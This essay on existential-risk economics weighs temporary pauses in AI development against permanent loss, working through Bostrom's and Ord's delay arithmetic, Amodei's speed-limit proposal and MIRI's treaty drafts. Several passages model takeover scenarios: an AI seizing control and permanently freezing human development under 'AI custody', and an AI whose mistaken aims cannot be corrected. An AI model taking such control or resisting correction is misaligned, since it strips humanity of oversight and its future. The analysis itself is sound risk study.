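# What a Temporary Technology Pause Costs Compared with Losing the Future for Good

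## How delay and permanent loss are measured

Astronomical waste is the value lost when humanity delays settling space and leaves the resources of the reachable universe unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2003 and calculated that every second of delay forgoes an enormous number of possible lives. He argued that anyone who cares about those lives should still put safety ahead of speed, because a delay removes only a small part of the future, while a catastrophe that rules out expansion removes all of it.

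A freeze is a halt to the development of advanced technology, whoever enforces it and however long it lasts. Governments might impose one for a century, after which people could resume development. An AI system that gained control might keep people alive but impose one for good. The two freezes might look much the same to someone living in the tenth year. Measured over the whole future, however, the permanent freeze loses tens of millions of times as much as the temporary one, at least under Bostrom's assumptions.

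The century-long halt is a delay. The AI's halt is an existential catastrophe: an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what it can become. Nobody has to die for an event to qualify. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list permanent human disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and from irreversible collapse, and they allow that people under it might be healthy and even prosperous. Their test is whether any realistic means of restoring human influence remains. If one does, the loss is severe but not existential. AI custody, a state in which AI systems hold lasting control while humans stay alive under limits they cannot lift, fails that test by definition. (Bostrom's own wording in 2003 concerned "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could take in the AI itself. Whether an AI's use of the galaxies might make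 up for what humans lose is a separate question about value.)

Writers often use "astronomical waste" for both the cost of delay and the loss from extinction. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, recommends keeping "waste" for delay and using "astronomical stakes" for extinction. Separate terms are useful because Bostrom's whole argument is a comparison of the two.

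### Counting the lives

Bostrom took the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to be about 10¹³. An advanced civilisation could surround a star with computing machinery, and he cited an estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for each star, or 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so the machinery could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

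That figure assumes that a computer simulating a brain in enough detail would have experiences, which many people doubt, so Bostrom repeated the calculation for people with ordinary bodies. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and delay would lose over 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives per second. Bostrom declined to rely on a much higher existing estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which was based on the rate at which the universe's entropy increases. That estimate assumes that a civilisation could put all of the lost order to productive use, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

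The estimates differ by up to 23 orders of magnitude, but this hardly affects the comparison between delay and permanent loss, because the number of lives appears on both sides and cancels. If the supercluster's resources stay usable for a billion years, or ten million centuries, the whole future holds 10⁴⁵ lives on the digital count. Cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point saves 10⁴³ of them in expectation, while a century of delay loses 10³⁸. The reduction in risk therefore saves as many lives as 100,000 centuries of delay, or 10 million years, would lose. With biological humans, the corresponding numbers are 10³⁰, 10²⁸ and 10²³, and the answer is again 10 million years.

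Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays people could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. On this reasoning, a utilitarian who began by wanting to hurry technology along should care first about whether expansion happens and only then about when.

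Bostrom held that even the slightest effect on the probability of expansion outweighs any effect on its timing. Strictly speaking, that is too strong, because a year's delay would matter more than a small enough change in probability. Finding how small that change must be requires estimating what share of everything attainable a year's delay would lose.

### From lives to fractions

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimated how much of the universe passes permanently out of reach each year. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach some galaxies, even at the speed of light. The region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year, its radius shrinks by about one light year and about three galaxies pass out of reach.

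Three galaxies a year is a huge loss in absolute terms, thousands of stars every second by Ord's estimate, but a tiny fraction of the total. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the fraction lost each year is three times one light year divided by 16.5 billion light years, or about one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion. (Three galaxies out of 20 billion would be closer to one part in seven billion, but the 20 billion is rounded up from 17.5 billion.) Ord (2020) had already used the same rate in *The precipice*, and argued that the relative loss is what matters and that receding galaxies therefore give humanity no reason for a desperate rush.

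The delay loss, written d, is the fraction of attainable value lost per year of waiting, which is one part in five billion. At that rate, a century of delay loses 2 parts in 100 million, and losing one per cent takes 50 million years. This rate also gives the threshold missing from Bostrom's claim. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about one part in five billion. Ord points out that an equally small gain in the speed of spacecraft, or in the quality of what people do on arrival, would also justify the delay.

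Ord's exchange rate is 50 million years and Bostrom's was 10 million because they measured different things. Bostrom had in mind the lifespan of galaxies, and his "over 10 million years" fits a loss spread evenly across one billion years, which is a cautious reading of "billions". Ord worked out how quickly the reachable region contracts. He also argued that the burning of the stars matters less than it seems to, because less than 0.1% of a star's mass ever leaves it as starlight. If a civilisation could use even a modest part of the rest, for instance by dropping matter into black holes, the light that escaped before it arrived would be a trivial loss. It is far from certain that a civilisation could do this, but the two rates differ only by a factor of five, and Bostrom's was a lower bound.

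The EA Forum entry reaches a similar figure using almost no astronomy. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if natural processes destroyed much more than one part in 10 billion of its usefulness each year.

Ord's number depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. The evidence for this has weakened. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes a catalogue of exploding stars which indicates that dark energy changes over time, and Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey also do not quite fit the leading theory. Ord considered this possibility. If dark energy varies but the expansion still accelerates, his results roughly hold.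 If the acceleration stops, they may not hold at all, though galaxies would then presumably remain in reach for longer and less would be lost by waiting. If Ord's estimate of d is too low, the error would have to be very large to change the comparison. Even if d were a hundred times larger, a century's delay would lose only 2 parts in a million.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* supports a better argument that delay loses value than the one based on galaxies. It represents humanity's future as a curve whose height at each moment is the value being realised then, so the area under the curve is the total value. A delay shifts the curve to the right, and the loss depends on whether the end of the curve shifts too. If something outside humanity's control fixes its end date, a year's delay replaces one year at the final level of value with one more year at today's level. If the end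 also comes a year later, nothing is lost, and humanity gains a year at today's level.

Delay reduces the value of the future only when there is a deadline, and the loss is smaller the further off the deadline is. The receding of galaxies sets a very distant one. If humanity will instead last a million years, as a typical species does, and nothing can extend this, a year's delay loses about one part in a million of that value and a century's delay loses one part in 10,000. These losses are 5,000 times those caused by the receding of galaxies. Even so, Ord judges that improving humanity's near-term chance of survival by one part in a million would be much easier than bringing all progress forward by a year.

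### Two formulas for a freeze

The loss of galaxies is only part of the potential harm of a freeze, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity's future while people wait. The background risk, h, is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe during a freeze.

After one year of a freeze, humanity still has its future with probability 1 − h, and that future has shrunk by the fraction d. The expected fraction left is (1 − h)(1 − d). After T years it is that product multiplied by itself T times. When h and d are small, the result is very nearly

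**retained share = exp(−(h + d)T)**

where exp is the exponential function and T is the length of the freeze in years. The retained share is the expected fraction of the future's value that survives a freeze. Weighting the future by the chance of reaching it is an old move: *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a cosmology paper from 2002, multiplies its count of future experience by a risk function in the same spirit.

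The exponential is an approximation for d as well, since the reachable region does not shrink by exactly the same proportion every year. The approximation is good for any freeze that people are likely to discuss. It gives a loss of 18% over a billion years, compared with Ord's figure of about 20%, and a loss of 86% over 10 billion years, compared with Ord's figure of about 80%.

Plenty of freezes have no end date, and for these a second formula is more useful. Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the release rate, the yearly chance that a freeze ends and development resumes. If λ is 0.01, the freeze has a 1% chance of ending each year and lasts 100 years on average. The probability density for an ending at time t is λ·exp(−λt). Multiply this by the share that would remain at that time, exp(−(h + d)t), add up over every possible t from zero to infinity, and the sum comes to

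**retained share = λ / (λ + h + d)**

One can treat release, catastrophe and the slow loss of galaxies as competing processes, each with a constant rate. The retained share is the release rate divided by the sum of the three rates.

The EA Forum entry uses an illustrative 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe per decade, which makes h 0.0001 a year. If d is one in five billion, or 0.0000000002, a freeze of exactly 100 years retains exp(−0.01), or 99.005%. A freeze that ends at random with λ = 0.01 retains 0.01/0.0101, or 99.010%. The second figure is slightly higher because an early release saves more than an equally late one loses. Nearly all of the missing one per cent comes from the background risk, which is 500,000 times as large as the delay loss. Without background risk, either freeze would retain 99.999998%.

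In the future where the AI halts human development for good, λ is zero, so the retained share is also zero, however small h and d are. That slightly overstates the loss, because the formulas leave out whatever is good about life during the freeze. Ord makes the same simplification when he values the world after an existential catastrophe at zero. He notes that this makes little difference, because if a tenth of the value remained, preventing the catastrophe would be worth only 10% less.

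The formulas also leave out the danger of the technology itself. They measure the value lost during a freeze, and that loss is justified only if people are more likely to succeed when they resume. To break even, the chance of success has to rise by the factor exp((h + d)T). In the example this is an increase of about 1%, so a century-long halt would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success from 80% to anything above 80.8%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises a 2021 model by Binder that has a similar trade-off. In that model, the best time to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. The delay loss is so much smaller than the background risk that including it would hardly change the date.

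### What the arithmetic assumes

All of this takes the impersonal view, which counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on our choices. The person-affecting view mainly counts the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway, some of whom may have only a few decades left to live. Bostrom's 2003 result was that very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. In his 2026 paper, he uses the person-affecting view and describes that earlier result as impersonal.

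The arithmetic also assumes that value adds up without limit, so that a civilisation in two billion galaxies is worth twice as much as the same civilisation in one billion. Ord's curve also requires that each bit of value can be assigned to a time, which rules out, for example, judging the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Bostrom thought a weaker requirement could be enough. The conclusion should still hold if some significant part of what matters adds up across people, though a firm ceiling on value would make a permanent loss smaller.

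Ord follows most moral philosophers in counting later value as much as earlier value. Even a very small yearly discount would be much larger than a delay loss of one part in five billion. Discounting the future because it may never arrive is sensible, but h already covers that possibility, so a further discount would count it twice.

Finally, these comparisons assume that the future would be good. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, since people commonly suppose that most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably secure at least the minimum conditions for a decent life. He may be right, but the formulas cannot test it. If the future were bad on balance, every comparison would reverse, so delay would be a benefit and an AI that permanently stopped humanity would have prevented a disaster.

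### Temporary and revisable

A freeze is temporary if it actually ends, and revisable if people can end or extend it when they learn something new. The two properties are easy to confuse because the freezes people usually propose are meant to have both.

An AI that blocked advanced technology for exactly 100 years and then shut itself down, with no means of override, would impose a temporary freeze that nobody could revise. If researchers established in the tenth year that the danger was imaginary, they would still have to wait another 90 years, and the freeze would end on schedule even if they discovered in the 99th year that the danger was worse than anyone had feared.

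A pause can also be revisable without being temporary, as with a treaty that has no expiry date and that any later conference could repeal but none ever does. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Their ban would be revisable as long as governments kept the power to repeal it, but whether it turned out to be temporary would depend on what people did several generations later.

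Neither formula accounts for who enforces the freeze or whether people can revise it. The AI with the 100-year timer and a human ban of the same length get the same retained share if the background risk is the same. The ability to revise the freeze can affect the result only indirectly, by changing how likely the freeze is to end, how dangerous the wait is, or how well things go when people resume. The second formula is especially crude here because a constant λ gives a continuing freeze the same chance of ending each year. People who can revise a ban might lift it when the danger has passed, and then the date of release would be evidence about safety. They might also lift it too early because they had grown tired of it.

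## A pause of months or a few years

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, set out a plan for slowing AI development without stopping it. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he proposes legislation that would include a speed limit, under which a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can keep control of the process. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

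This freeze is very mild and only partial, because research continues with the older models. But even if a 90-day wait delayed everything by the full 90 days, about 5 parts in 100 billion of the long-run future would be lost, at a delay loss of one part in five billion a year. The background risk, at the illustrative 0.01% a year, adds about a 1 in 40,000 chance of an existential catastrophe, so the pause would have to raise the chance of eventual success from 80% to about 80.002% to make up for it.

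Whether a pause helps depends on how much time it gains and what people do with that time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in a model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait for each new AI system delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in this model his 60-day wait gains about four months.

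### The deaths during a delay

These fractions don't include the people who die during a pause. Bostrom puts the number at 170,000 a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 15 million in 90 days.

Most people who die during the pause would have died anyway, because no existing AI could have saved them. But a pause can delay future cures. It would then harm the people who die between the date when the cures would have arrived and the date when they do, which may be years after the pause itself. Even in that interval, the delay would cause at most 15 million deaths, because treatments need trials and factories before they reach everyone, and some people would still die in accidents. At the death rate Bostrom assumes for a world with superintelligence, about 1.4 million people would still die every 90 days. If the AI killed people instead of curing them, the delay would not have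 caused any deaths.

At the upper limit, a 90-day pause would lead to the deaths of 15 million people, about 0.2% of everyone alive. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so for people now living, the pause breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. That is roughly a hundred times the reduction needed in the impersonal calculation, but it is still small.

### Surgery and the 97% threshold

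Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette its opponents often invoke. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and these risks add up. The operation carries a much larger risk of immediate death but could give the patient many healthy years. The patient might reasonably wait for a better surgeon, though not forever. Bostrom argues that everyone alive today is already in the patient's position, because without some radical advance in medicine they will all die within decades.

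His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

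which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which launching immediately is no better than never launching. It does not show that a 96% risk is acceptable when people could wait and reduce it. At the 97% risk, an immediate launch gives an average of 42 more years, from a 3% chance of a very long life and a 97% chance of immediate death. If safety research cut the risk by a tenth each year, waiting about 16 years would raise the average to roughly 780 years. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

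### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore moves on to the question of timing. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, set at 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400. Let p₀ be the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone. Safety work reduces that chance by a fraction g each year, and r = −ln(1 − g) is the same rate in continuous form. If the launch happens after t years, the expected remaining life is

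**E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀·exp(−rt))/m₁**

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second part multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well, and then by 1,400 years. Setting the slope of E to zero gives the best waiting time:

**t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]**

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

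Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, so that 20% becomes 18% after one year. Then r is 0.105, and the best wait is about 8 months if the initial risk is 20% and 9.4 years if it is 50%. In both cases, the launch comes when the risk falls to 18.6%. At that level, another year of research would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would reduce people's chance of benefiting by about the same amount. Because the rule ties the launch to a level of risk rather than a date, recalculating every year gives people no reason to keep postponing, provided the research is working.

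The best waiting time does not always get longer as safety research slows. With a 50% initial risk and progress of 90% a year, the best wait is about 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. With progress of only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately at 50% risk, because people would die faster than the danger declined. This last result follows directly from counting only the remaining years of people now alive, and many readers will take it as a reason to doubt the model.

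Bostrom then adds time preference, the tendency to care less about a year of life the further off it is. This makes the distant centuries less valuable and favours a longer wait. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, time preference can instead favour a shorter wait, because people want the better life sooner. Even so, with a time preference of 3% a year and safety progress of 10%, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above about 34%, however good that life might be.

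The table applies these changes to the case of 10% yearly safety progress. The last row follows a test that one reader of the paper proposed, in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations.

| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% time preference | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
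| 3% time preference, life afterwards twice as good | 24.7% or below | none | 6.7 years |
| Basic model, giving up 10% of expected life | about 6% | 10.9 years | 19.6 years |

The last row has a large effect because expected life changes slowly around the best launch date. With a starting risk of 20%, launching immediately gives an average life of 1,120 years, and waiting the ideal 8 months adds only about ten months. People could wait another decade and lose fairly little expected life, while the chance of losing humanity's future would fall by about 12 percentage points. On the impersonal view, that reduction is worth vastly more than what is lost by delaying ten years.

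The basic model also makes waiting look deadlier than it is. At its annual death rate of 1/40, about 200 million people would die each year, compared with 62 million at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. He chose 1/40 because it gives the right average remaining life, but most people now alive are fairly young, and most of their risk of dying lies decades ahead. With the actual death rate, rising gradually as today's population ages, the best wait for a starting risk of 20% is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

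The best date also varies from person to person. With 10% yearly progress, someone who expects to live another ten years does best with a launch at 48% risk, while someone who expects to live another 60 does best with a launch at 13%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would generally shorten the wait, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and fewer years left.

Better medicine would have the opposite effect. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years with the same risk of death they now face in less than ten. Critics objected that the paper treats this as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the surgery analogy is much weaker if the patient may soon have a safer treatment.

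People may also value additional years less the more they have. Few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom models this with a utility function that has a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. The waits become only somewhat longer. With that curvature, a life of 1,400 years is still worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, so the break-even risk when the choice is to launch now or never falls only from 97% to about 93%.

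### Pausing late

So far, safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up sharply once a system capable of becoming superintelligent existed, because researchers could then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. He assumes very fast progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. After that, progress would return to roughly its pace before the system existed, and eventually become very slow.

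In this version, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. It can even be worth hurrying through the earlier stage to reach the productive one sooner, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's wait also begins when there is a new model to examine, but its 60 to 90 days would cover only the beginning of Bostrom's fast period. Bostrom's strategy depends on people being able to stop at the right moment. If they might fail to recognise a dangerous system, or if competitors would not let them pause, hurrying could use up time they would later need.

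Bostrom also considers a case in which nobody knows whether a new system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they help identify very dangerous systems. Their value depends on people being free to change the launch date in response.

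Pauses can also do harm. If one comes too early and nothing happens, people may be less willing to pause when it matters. Hardware may keep improving, so that AI advances abruptly once the pause ends, or the work may move to less careful developers. Bostrom also warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading company uses its own lead to pause, because such a pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead is now only a few months.

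### Other people's lives

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper reckless. He objects mainly that it considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to future generations. Bostrom states this restriction openly, but Häggström accuses him of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should move quickly, and the modest one that Bostrom was only working out what follows from one moral view.

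The paper gives some support to both sides. Its title refers to existing people, and it repeatedly disclaims policy advice. Yet its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only on a person-affecting view. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he did not necessarily endorse that view all things considered, but saw it as one possible part of a more plausible position. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but as critics in the same discussion pointed out, a government can care less about future generations than about its own voters and still care a good deal about whether humanity survives.

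Häggström also objects that the paper mostly measures wellbeing when it ought to consider what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but argues that its effects roughly cancel out because the young care about the old and the old care about the young. This argument covers only relatives who are alive now. The calculation leaves out any desire for humanity to continue after one's own death, and the last row of the table shows how much even a modest preference of this kind could matter.

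Häggström also objects that the people affected haven't consented. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he says might be too much even for him, but he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is his strongest criticism, because the calculation shows what might benefit an average person under certain assumptions, and a surgeon who had shown that much would still need the patient's permission.

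### Why economists tolerate less risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious result with a standard economic model. In the model, a benevolent planner must decide whether to develop transformative AI, AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people. Developing it could lead to extremely rapid growth, or to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In their preferred version, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse to develop the technology at all if the risk could not be eliminated.

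The main reason is the way they value wealth. They use the function

**u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)**

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. Suppose that θ is 2 and people consume ten times the minimum. Their utility is then 0.9 and the maximum is 1, so even infinite wealth would be worth only 11% more than what they already have. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, the planner should not accept more than a 10% chance of immediate extinction in return. With θ at 1.5, the limit is about 32%. When θ is 1 or less there is no ceiling, and enough growth could justify a very large risk.

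Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour support them, though they warn that nobody knows how well such studies describe attitudes to extinction. They also suggest that a few political leaders or company heads with an unusually high tolerance for risk may make the real decision.

Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 is much lower and applies to years of life instead of consumption, which accounts for a large part of the gap. If 1,400 years were worth only twice as much as 40, his 97% threshold would fall to 50%. Another difference is that Growiec and Prettner's planner gains wealth, while Bostrom's patients gain centuries of life, which may lose value more slowly. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which the tolerable risk rises greatly once AI can also reduce mortality, so economic methods do not always lead to caution.

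The models also differ in what happens if nobody builds the AI. In Bostrom's calculation, everyone whose interests count soon dies. In Growiec and Prettner's, humanity carries on and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, so extinction destroys a long future. The surgery analogy depends on this difference, because each person alive today has a fatal condition but humanity as a whole may not. Growiec and Prettner add that people might reasonably accept a higher risk of their own death than of everyone dying, since their children and grandchildren could outlive them.

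Their planner also has to consider that an AI might begin with good aims but be impossible to correct when people discover that those aims were mistaken. If there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 50% chance that it then takes control, and a 50% chance that it then has the wrong aims, the risk from bad aims at the outset is 12.5%. A 50% chance that an initially well-behaved AI cannot be corrected adds 6.25 percentage points, for a total of about 19%. Bostrom's basic model includes only the danger at launch.

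Finally, the models define failure differently. Bostrom measures the risk that people die, and he notes that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher still, perhaps even 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. People might live for centuries in good health under AI custody, and his life-year calculation would count that as a success unless it gave those lives a low quality weight. Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, group permanent disempowerment with extinction.

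## A treaty ban lasting decades

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would cause human extinction. The ban would probably last for decades. According to Bostrom, they suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses should eventually help humanity build superintelligence safely, and those people would first have to be born and grow up.

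### How each ban could end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors work, drafted a treaty to go with the book. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a ban "of unlimited duration". Member states would meet to review it every three years, but changing the main text would require all of them to agree, so a single objector could keep the ban in place. A 15-member council could adjust technical details by majority vote, including how much computing power developers may use to train an AI. The limits could therefore rise gradually, but permitting superintelligence would still need every member's agreement.

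A country could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", wording that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But if the treaty worked as intended, leaving would not free the country to build superintelligence. During those 12 months, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Afterwards, other countries could still stop it with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

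*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a second MIRI draft, keeps the same terms on duration, review and withdrawal, but control would go to an executive council that starts with only two members, the United States and China. The council could amend the agreement by consensus and ignore recommendations from other countries. This ban would be easier to lift than the first, since two governments can agree more easily than nearly two hundred, but either could block the change.

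Neither draft's article on duration sets conditions for lifting the ban, but Scher and colleagues suggest some in their discussion of the agreement. They would want AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, to have succeeded at related problems for years and to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

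The third proposal sets conditions for ending a ban but no mechanism for carrying it out. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its short *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence and has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The signatories want the ban to stay until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. A technology that scientists considered safe could therefore remain illegal because the public did not want it. Polling cited by thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*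 found 64% agreement with the call and only 5% support for the status quo, so the second condition might take time to meet.

| | First MIRI draft | Second MIRI draft | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Until both conditions hold |
| Review | Every three years | Every three years | Not specified |
| Who could lift it | All member states, with no objections | The council, initially the US and China | Not specified |
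| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and surrender of AI chips | The same | Not specified |
| Conditions for lifting | None | Suggestions outside the treaty text | Scientific consensus and public support |

All three bans can be revised, but none is certain to be temporary. A treaty with no end date can end within a few decades, as the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles did in 2019, but it can also last indefinitely.

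### Why the authors accept a long wait

Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last "potentially decades", mainly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a five-year pause might make AI much safer than the current race would, but it might also be too short. A treaty that allows a long halt still lets leaders choose a shorter one if alignment turns out to be easy. Governments would also want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

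AI companies hope to save time by having AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work if done very carefully, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

A ban also has to last as long as the research takes, which is why the drafts restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, in a little over four years a run small enough to go unmonitored could achieve what now takes 10²⁴ operations, so a treaty that controlled only chips could hardly last for decades.

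Controlling ideas is harder. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep secret science apart from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and track their jobs. They concede that controls would have to be much tighter once existing AI systems could do a large share of AI research, since governments would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it. Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to restrain this kind of work, which suggests that the point is already close.

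### Danger during the wait

Suppose a ban works and lasts 50 years. The galaxies that pass out of reach in that time amount to one part in 100 million of the future. At the illustrative background risk of 0.01% a year, the chance of an existential catastrophe during the ban is 1 − exp(−0.005), or about 0.5%, and this risk accounts for almost all of the expected loss. To make up for that loss, the ban would have to raise the chance of eventual success from 80% to about 80.4%.

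A ban postpones transition risk but prolongs state risk. State risk is the risk of remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A nuclear war, for example, is more likely sometime in the next 50 years than in the next year alone. Transition risk is the risk of moving to a new technology, such as launching the first superintelligence. Humanity faces this risk once, and the length of the wait matters only if it changes how dangerous the move is. If the launch went well, the superintelligence might also remove most of the state risk.

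McAleese (2022) roughly compared the two in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Delay then reduces the total risk as long as all other dangers add less than about one percentage point a year. A background risk of 0.01% a year is a hundred times smaller than this threshold. McAleese stresses that his estimates are very uncertain, but delay would still reduce the total risk if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

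A ban compares less favorably if other dangerous technologies arrive while it is in force. McAleese mentions synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, each of which might bring its own transition risk. People who already had a safe superintelligence could use its help with those transitions, while people under a ban would have to manage without it. Treating h as constant ignores this possibility, since h may start low and rise sharply in the 30th year. However, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes using the extra time to make critical infrastructure more resilient, which would lower the background risk.

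### The case against standing still

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In their basic model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative risk, X, is the area under the curve of yearly risk over time, and the chance of never having a human-caused existential catastrophe is exp(−X).

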